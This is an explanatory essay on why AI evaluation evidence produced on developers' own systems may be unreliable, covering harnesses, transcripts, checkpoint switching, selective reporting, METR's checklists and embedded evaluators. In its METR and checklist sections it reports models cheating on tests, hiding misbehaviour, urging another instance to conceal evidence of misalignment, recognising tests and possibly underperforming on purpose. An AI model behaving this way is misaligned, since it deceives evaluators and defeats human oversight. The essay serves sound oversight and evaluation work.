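# Trusting AI evaluation evidence produced on the developer's own systems

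## How evaluation evidence is made, and who controls it

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, or how it tends to behave, under stated conditions. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, run evaluations to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. They cite the results when they tell governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release. Outside bodies also run evaluations, including the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research and government institutes in Britain and the United States.

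Nearly all of this testing depends on computers owned and run by the developer, the company that trains the model. The developer also holds the model and often the test records. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that assesses the model or checks the developer's own assessment. Evaluators therefore work largely from evidence that the developer, which has a stake in the result, produced or could have influenced. How much of that evidence to believe depends first on how it was produced.

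### From prompt to score

In early evaluations, a model answered a question and an evaluator judged the answer. Current models act as agents, using tools and working through a task over many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) stresses that an agent's performance depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, runs it and scores the result. Its settings can change a score substantially. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%.

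In one example run, the model must write a program that passes a set of hidden tests. An evaluator outside the developer reaches the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to software on someone else's computers.

The run starts on the evaluator's machine, where the harness sets up an environment, typically an isolated virtual computer with the task's files and a command line, and saves the task, settings and time in a job record. It then sends the prompt to the developer's servers, which hold the checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). A developer saves many checkpoints and can apply different safeguards to each, so the model name in the evaluator's request does not establish which version replies. The server logs that could identify the version belong to the developer.

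The model first writes a chain of thought, the text of its reasoning before it answers, and then an action, such as a command to list the files. Both are generated on the developer's servers, and the developer decides whether the evaluator gets the raw chain of thought or only what follows it. The harness runs the command in the environment, captures the output and sends it back to the model. ReAct, the simplest harness METR uses, only repeats these steps, according to METR's (2026) comparison of harnesses.

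During the run, the harness writes a transcript, which records the prompts, the model's outputs and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A transcript is one kind of log, the general word for any record of events that a computer system writes, such as network or job records. In API testing, the evaluator holds the transcript. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes how METR staff reach unreleased models through an internal proxy that checks every request, and read the transcripts on METR's own platform, where only researchers authorised for that model can open them.

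When the model submits its program, a scoring script on the evaluator's machine runs the hidden tests and records a pass or a fail. Somebody still has to read the transcript, because the model could have passed by finding the answer file rather than writing a good program. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explained in late 2025 that it no longer relies on spot checks for this because they can miss infrequent behaviour, and that reading every transcript by hand takes too long. Instead, it has several AI models flag suspicious passages, and people check the flags. It recommends marking runs that break the rules as failures.

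### Three arrangements

The developer may do all of this itself and publish a report. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, internal teams typically test both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Outsiders can then re-run selected tests, review the methods, or examine whether the results support the conclusions. The Forum acknowledges that exact replication may not be feasible where a test relies on intellectual property or infrastructure that the company cannot safely share. Outside review can also rely on very little material. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

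In API testing, the evaluator runs its own tasks in its own harness and keeps the transcripts, but the developer still chooses the checkpoint, the safeguards around it, the dates and the depth of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths. With black-box access, the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. White-box access gives the evaluator all the internals and lets it retrain the model. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and only briefly. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats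 at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

An evaluator can also have complete transcripts on its own disks and still not be free to let a third party check them. In contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's confidential information includes the outputs of its unreleased models and any work the evaluator created with them, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing.

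The evaluator may instead work on the developer's premises and read the developer's own records. One reason to do this is that some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which works in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. The team can see far more than an API would return, but it does so on Anthropic's machines.

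| | Developer tests and reports | Evaluator tests through the API | Evaluator works on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and the servers that run them | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Harness and task environment | Developer | Evaluator | Usually developer |
| Transcripts | Developer; outsiders see what it reports | Evaluator, often under a confidentiality agreement | Developer; evaluator can read them |
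| Server logs and the full list of the developer's own runs | Developer | Developer | Developer; evaluator can read what its access covers |

The top row never changes because the weights are the product. Whoever copies them has the model, with or without its safeguards. Even partial access leaks some information. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred a model's internal dimensions from the token probabilities that an API returned. Thieves also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 report that attackers stole one of its API keys, though that key gave access only to public models. A developer can cancel a stolen key but cannot recover control of stolen weights. Developers withhold other information for similar reasons. Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such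 as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks, since an API can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without the weights leaving the developer's servers, and other industries have long let auditors read sensitive documents in supervised rooms. Their proposals would let evaluators see more, but the computers would still belong to the developer.

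### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

For an evaluation from June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the API before OpenAI released it. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated written answers to a questionnaire about key claims. This was generous access by the standards of outside testing. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published summary. METR understood, informally, that they would look only for confidential material, and it reported changing no conclusions at their request. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted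 as robust formal oversight". Donors fund METR, but it also receives model access and tokens from the developers it evaluates.

METR set out to measure the model's time horizon. It gives a model many software tasks, each with a figure for how long a skilled person needs, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

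*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon: at *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half. One of the method's main authors warned, in a METR (2026) note on its limitations, that people often misread *h* as the time a model can work unattended. It measures the human labour that the model can replace.

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task the model extracted hidden source code showing the expected answer. On others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on its ReAct harness. It normally marks such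 runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with an existing model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven full working weeks.

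The formula helps explain why the spread is so wide. *h* depends on tasks near the limit of the model's ability, which for a strong model are the long ones. When METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it used here, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. If a handful of long tasks change from failures to successes, the data no longer contain a region where the model fails more than half the time. The curve then crosses one half beyond the longest tasks, where no data constrain it. If the same runs are discarded instead, several of the most informative tasks have no data.

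Whether the result looked ordinary or alarming therefore depended on how METR judged individual runs, and METR could judge them only by examining what the model had done. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first-pass figure for that model was roughly 13 hours and fell to about 6 after human reviewers found reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut). Even the lower figure may be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

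METR declined to call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. After its own measurement failed, METR therefore relied partly on the developer's numbers.

### Where false evidence can come from

Honest error is probably the most common source of faulty evaluation evidence. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and noticed the difference only because those evaluators had posted their transcripts. When METR revised its task suite for Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring function had errors. The problems in both cases were unintentional,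 but they still made scores wrong or not comparable.

The developer could also make the evidence misleading, and release dates, competitors and regulators give it motives to do so. It wouldn't have to forge any text. Charnock and colleagues worry about developers that select favourable runs, or that report results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets round them. A developer could also put a different checkpoint behind the API from the one it plans to release, so that the evaluator's transcripts are accurate but describe the wrong model. One employee with the right permissions could do some of this without the company's knowledge.

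The model itself can also produce false evidence. A model that cheats gets a pass for work it did not do, and one that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. Some models also hide what they have done. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges current systems still relatively bad at concealment, because recent incidents left plenty of traces in reasoning and logs. Rein still advises treating the transcripts and reasoning of a potentially hostile model as untrusted input, because the model wrote much of what they contain and an agent with enough access to the recording system could alter the rest.

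## What a transcript must satisfy before it supports a claim

Suppose that in the programming run the model comes across the file of hidden answers, leaves it alone and writes a working program. Someone who reads the transcript concludes that this model does not cheat on programming tasks. The conclusion needs five premises, and the transcript cannot establish any of them on its own:

1. The record matched events when the harness wrote it (faithful recording).
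2. Nobody has changed the record since (integrity).
3. The model that ran is the model the claim is about (identity).
4. The evidence leaves out no relevant run or entry (completeness).
5. The model behaves in the conditions the claim covers as it did in the test (representativeness).

If a transcript meets the conditions of faithful recording and integrity, a reader can infer that the events it describes happened on a computer. Identity lets the reader attribute those events to a particular model. Completeness lets the reader calculate how often such events occurred in the test, and representativeness lets the reader apply that frequency to the settings where people use the model.

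One genuine transcript of the right model doing something is enough to support the claim that it can, however many other runs are missing. The claim that a model never or rarely does something needs all five premises, and safety claims usually take this form.

### The wrong model: Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released for download.

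LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena had good records throughout because it had collected the answers and votes itself, and neither was in dispute. But the records covered a different model from the one people could download.

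Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena replied, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. The Decoder quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as admitting in a later interview with the Financial Times that results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

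Cost can also lead a company to switch models. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, note that a better model may cost more to run, which gives a provider reason to serve customers a different model from the one it advertised. They conclude that a user has to confirm that the provider ran the model on the benchmark, that the model reached the stated score, and that the provider is still serving the same model later. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a company may instead be tempted to submit a weaker or better-guarded version than the one it will use. Evaluators can look for a switch by statistically comparing samples of outputs.

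### Records that are wrong from the start, or change later

Recording can fail even when everything else is in order. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems. In July 2025 it tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, the hardest part, but the connection to xAI's servers kept failing. Epoch AI sent the 8 affected problems, out of 48, straight to scoring, which generally marked them wrong (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%.

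Epoch AI published the number of technical errors, so its readers could allow for them. Readers who saw only the scores would have mistaken dropped connections for failed attempts at the mathematics. In a safety test, the same fault can make a model look better if the harness records a timeout as "no harmful action".

Integrity can fail in a variant of the programming example where the model passes by opening the answer file. The harness records the command correctly, but a week later an employee with permission to edit the log deletes that line. The transcript comes from the right model, the harness recorded the run accurately, and no run is missing, but the pass now looks honest to a reader.

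People also have good reasons to correct old results. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem, re-graded models' answers from earlier runs and changed the affected scores. It recorded the date, the reason and the models' names in a public changelog. Readers can trace and reverse a recorded change like this if the original answers survive, but they can't do so when an edit is made silently.

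### Missing runs

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of its runs, and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance that a batch of *n* runs contains no misbehaviour is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

For a behaviour that appears in 2% of runs, a batch of 100 has a 0.98^100, or 13%, chance of showing none of it. If the developer runs *k* batches, the chance that at least one of them is clean is

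1 − (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*)^*k*

With ten batches, this comes to about 76%. The developer can then hand over 100 genuine, unedited transcripts from the right model in which nothing goes wrong.

If an evaluator receives a batch of 100 runs in which the behaviour never occurs, and believes it is the only batch, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in less than about 3% of runs. If the developer chose that batch as the best of ten, the upper limit rises to about 5%. The evaluator would learn far more from seeing all ten batches. If the behaviour occurred in 2% of runs, they should contain about 20 instances, and the chance of finding none in 1,000 runs would be roughly two in a billion. To correct for the selection, the evaluator needs to know how many batches there were, which they can't learn from the clean batch alone. A developer can help by publishing a cryptographic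 commitment to its test plan before testing starts. This is a short value that fixes the plan without revealing it.

A developer can hide a behaviour by choosing which whole batches to report only if the behaviour is rare. If it occurs in 10% of runs, only about one in 38,000 batches of 100 runs will be free of it. A developer that drops individual runs faces no such limit, because it can leave out every bad run.

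On a leaderboard, the same selection raises scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let some developers test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, so selection, in addition to the switch of versions, may have raised Maverick's score of 1417. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The team also submitted one checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the leaderboard under two names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

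LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of those two ratings overlap, so that the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but noise is also what a developer exploits by choosing the best of several results. If each rating has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* identical entries will on average exceed the true rating by

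*c*(*N*) × *σ*

where *c* is about 1.5 for ten entries and 2.25 for fifty. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits a *σ* of 5. In the Aya experiment the intervals were roughly 20 points either side, so *σ* was nearer 10 and fifty entries would have gained over 20 points. Singh and colleagues also simulated gains of 50 points or more, and LMArena fairly complains that they had picked the spread between variants themselves.

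LMArena adds that the bias fades as new visitors vote. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the ratings as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This is a reasonable remedy for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but a safety evaluation usually ends before release, so no later runs offset a lucky batch.

### Behaviour under other conditions

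A complete and accurate set of records from the right model can still mislead readers about what the model can do outside the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks for hacking tests when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving the relevant context as a run grows long. A harness without compaction would have produced accurate transcripts of failed attacks, even though an attacker with a better harness might have succeeded. In the UK institute's network tests, scores were still rising at the largest budget tried. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound.

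The model may also react to being tested. For example, Apollo Research found signs that the model suspected it was in an alignment test in 52% of one set of GPT-5.5 samples.

Evaluators can always make their evidence representative of a claim by narrowing the claim. "The model failed to break into this network with this harness and 100 million tokens" is as reliable as the records behind it. But that claim is of little use to a government that wants to know what criminals could do with the model. A claim about criminals needs evidence from conditions closer to theirs.

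### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In practice an outsider often sees only that two scores disagree. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with 2% for existing models, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the benchmark itself and got a score of about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*.

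Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons for the difference, none of which requires OpenAI to have made a false statement. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, it may have given the model more computing power for each answer, or the results may differ because OpenAI tested on an early set of 180 problems and Epoch AI on a later set of 290.

The choice of problems probably can't explain all of it. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if all 29 had been among the original 180, and the model had also solved the ten problems that Epoch AI has since made public, it would have scored 22%.

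There is better evidence for the other two. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI observed that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The higher score made the headlines, but OpenAI had also published the lower one, which was in line with what Epoch AI later measured. Glazer read the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, found it extremely long, and was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

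The released o3 was also a different model from the one shown in December. OpenAI confirmed this, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products, and did not offer it with the December level of computing power. The December model had scored 76% on ARC Prize's puzzles with low compute and 88% with high. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. Part of that drop may be due to training data, because OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of the puzzle dataset.

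OpenAI's 25.2% was therefore probably an accurate score for a system that customers never received. As evidence about the released o3, it fell short on identity and representativeness. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs and could not say how much of the gap each cause explained without the checkpoint, the harness, the budget and the list of problems. OpenAI now asks evaluators to report most of these details in its 2026 playbook.

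### Independence and the quality of the test

FrontierMath also drew criticism unrelated to any transcript, because OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI had needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. The Decoder reported that only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training on the material.

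These facts concern the evaluator's independence, meaning its freedom to choose its questions, reach its own conclusions and publish them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and in auditing, and find ways to be paid that depend less on the company they audit. But an evaluator's independence doesn't determine whether the records it receives are accurate. Epoch AI published o3's score of 10% although OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and Grok 4's score of 2% although xAI had paid for that evaluation. If either company had served Epoch AI the wrong checkpoint, complete financial independence would not have helped it notice.

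Accurate records also don't guarantee a sound test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, so 42% of the benchmark had contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The harness had recorded models' answers to the faulty questions, but some of the marks were meaningless. No check on the records would have found the errors, because they were in the questions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The correction therefore invalidated earlier claims about what share of such problems a model could solve, but mostly not claims that one model was better than another.

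### Do developers have a reason to lie?

One might object that all this is too suspicious, since a large company has a lot to lose from faking a test. Customers try the product themselves, and employees talk, as LeCun did. The Maverick mismatch became public within days. Fortune (2025) wrote of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" at OpenAI over little more than its undisclosed funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems. If that was enough to damage OpenAI's reputation, forged transcripts would damage it far more.

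Developers also gain from favorable results. Singh and colleagues describe the leaderboard's enormous influence on the press, the industry and academia, and a poor safety result can delay a release. The fear of exposure is also weakest where evaluators most need it. Outsiders caught the Maverick mismatch because anyone could download the released model and compare. Nobody outside can repeat a test on a model the developer uses only internally, or on a checkpoint it has deleted.

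Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word, and the top level is the only one at which an auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the bottom level. For now, much of the confidence that transcripts are not forged comes from the company's incentives. Those incentives probably make outright forgery rare, because it requires several people to keep quiet and gains a developer little that it could not get by choosing among genuine runs.

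Selection and error can distort a result without any dishonesty. When ARC Prize ran o3 on its highest reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. The puzzles it answered tended to be the easier ones, though nobody had selected them. If ARC Prize had counted the missing 63 as failures, the score would have been about 30%. ARC Prize noticed the pattern and kept the result off its leaderboard, but a busier or less careful team could have published 82% in good faith.

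A team can also select results unintentionally by checking bad ones more closely than good ones. Suppose engineers see misbehaviour in a batch of 100 runs and suspect the harness. They look for a bug, nearly always find a small one, fix it and run the batch again. When a batch comes back clean, they report it without looking for bugs. If the fixes make no difference and the model misbehaves in 2% of runs, they will get a clean batch after seven or eight attempts on average. They may sincerely believe that the bugs invalidated the earlier batches.

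## The developer's word: checklists, interviews, redactions and embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator who wants to know how many batches a developer ran, or what it rewarded the model for in training, usually has to ask the developer. The evaluator checks the answer against other answers and any available records, and asks again about inconsistencies. Most outside assurance of frontier models still works this way. METR has turned the questions into a standard list and has written frankly about how far the answers can be trusted.

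### The assurance checklist

METR introduced its assurance checklist in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The checklist lists assumptions that METR's conclusions depend on, and the developer states in writing whether it can confirm each one. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. The public could not read the checklist. Sato, of METR, said in an online discussion that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and that no redaction had affected the conclusions.

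METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar checklist in full. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued partly that Opus 4 was too unreliable for anything so complex, because the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.

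That argument needs an upper limit on the model's ability, but a test gives only a lower limit. Suppose an evaluator accurately measures a time horizon of two hours and thinks sabotage would take a horizon of 40. If the model reaches 40 hours when the developer's staff use a tool the evaluator has never seen, the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the model falls short of what sabotage requires. To treat a score as an upper limit, the evaluator has to rule out every reason the true ability might be higher, and often only the people who trained the model know whether such a reason exists. Each of the main checklist items rules out one such reason.

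| METR asked Anthropic to confirm that | If this is untrue |
|---|---|
| No training aimed to reduce a relevant capability silently | The developer lowered the score |
| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen internally | The developer can get more out of the model than METR measured |
| METR knew of any surprising innovation, such as a scratchpad shared between many instances | METR tested a weaker system than the one in use |
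| The model did not do especially large amounts of computation between visible tokens | The model could plan without leaving a trace in the transcript |
| METR saw the raw chain of thought, and training had not punished the model for reasoning about misbehaviour | The reasoning may look innocent when the behaviour is not |
| Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training | The model may have lowered the score |

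Several items cover only what the developer knows. For example, one assumption is that the model "is not known" to have capabilities that METR lacked the means to reach. A developer that never looked for such capabilities can honestly confirm this. For deliberate underperformance, METR closed this gap by also asking Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected the behaviour. No item directly addresses whether the logs are unaltered or include every run. The closest is a general assurance that METR has received all the information researchers would consider essential for an upper estimate of the model's dangerous abilities.

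### Asking people who have not seen the answers

METR could check Anthropic's replies against some other material, though most of it also came from Anthropic. Anthropic shared the unredacted risk report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not read the company's answers. Anyone who had read them might repeat them, knowingly or not, and be less likely to contradict them by accident. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time the review appeared in October 2025, METR had managed to interview one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

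One interview tests very little. Suppose a tenth of the people METR might talk to know that an answer is wrong and would say something that gives it away. The chance that *m* interviews all miss it is

0.9^*m*

This is 90% for one interview, 21% for fifteen, and below 10% only from the twenty-second. Even these figures assume that METR picks its interviewees at random. Volunteers are not a random sample, and perhaps only a handful of people know how a particular training run went.

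METR had also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the completed checklist, so that anyone who spotted an error could object. That is sensible, but it weakens the interviews, because it leaves fewer employees to question who haven't already seen the answers.

Employees can also be mistaken in good faith. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. This result is relevant to a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that AI was not yet transforming its research. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers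 from such surveys.

### The answer that Anthropic corrected

One group of items on the 2025 checklist concerned training pressure on the chain of thought. If training punishes a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down its intention. Anyone who later checks its reasoning for signs of bad intent will then miss some cases.

Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of its risk report. METR's questions revealed miscommunication within the company about its training methods. Anthropic later published information on the subject in the documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

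The correction affected the safety argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any dangerous intentions would have shown up somewhere. METR mostly agreed about complex tasks, but thought a model might be able to recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, since that is much simpler, especially after training of this kind. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report. METR still judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable.

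A cooperative company gave a wrong written answer on an important point, and a request for details was enough to correct it. Follow-up questions can therefore catch errors, but errors may remain in the answers METR did not pursue or could not check. For example, Anthropic's claim that the new models were not dramatically more capable than earlier ones rested partly on an estimate of how much more effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into training them. METR received the estimate and an account of the method but could not directly verify the figures.

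The value of a confirmation depends on how often a developer that has the problem would confirm anyway. Call that chance *r*, let *p* be the probability of the problem before anyone asks, and suppose that a developer without the problem always confirms. After a confirmation, the probability of the problem is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20% and *r* is one half, the developer's answer lowers the probability to 11%. If *r* is one tenth, the probability falls to about 2%. If the developer would confirm whatever the truth, it stays at 20%.

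Ignorance and dishonesty both raise *r*. Follow-up questions reduce ignorance, as they did here, but a developer that meant to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer with some plausible detail. When METR announced the review, it conceded that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the process.

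### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who can look things up themselves depend less on the developer's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these embedded evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

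According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the terms Anthropic announced in October let the METR team publish its conclusions without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also says that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. It is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

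OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on a defined subject. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards). It can sample checkpoints and training transcripts from that run, and sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

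Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims, the first of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. On a checklist, OpenAI would just confirm this claim, whereas Apollo will examine training data, checkpoints and records of interventions during training, and can run its own experiments. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building all such work around safety claims that the developer states and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify.

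The nonprofit Transluce has described the terms of its access in more detail than most. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of old transcripts. OpenAI approves which staff take part, supplies their devices and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well, but argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's promise.

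Two of the terms limit what the public can learn. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it, even though outsiders are least able to check such models themselves. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people who do not run the company will read it.

Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. An attestation is useful because it turns a casual remark into a statement the company is answerable for. But the interviews in METR's 2025 review were meant to catch employees contradicting the company, and a company is unlikely to attest to a contradiction. Apollo Research would then have to find proof elsewhere or tell readers that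 OpenAI declined to attest and how that limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research explaining the second option.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

In the first large test of embedded access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

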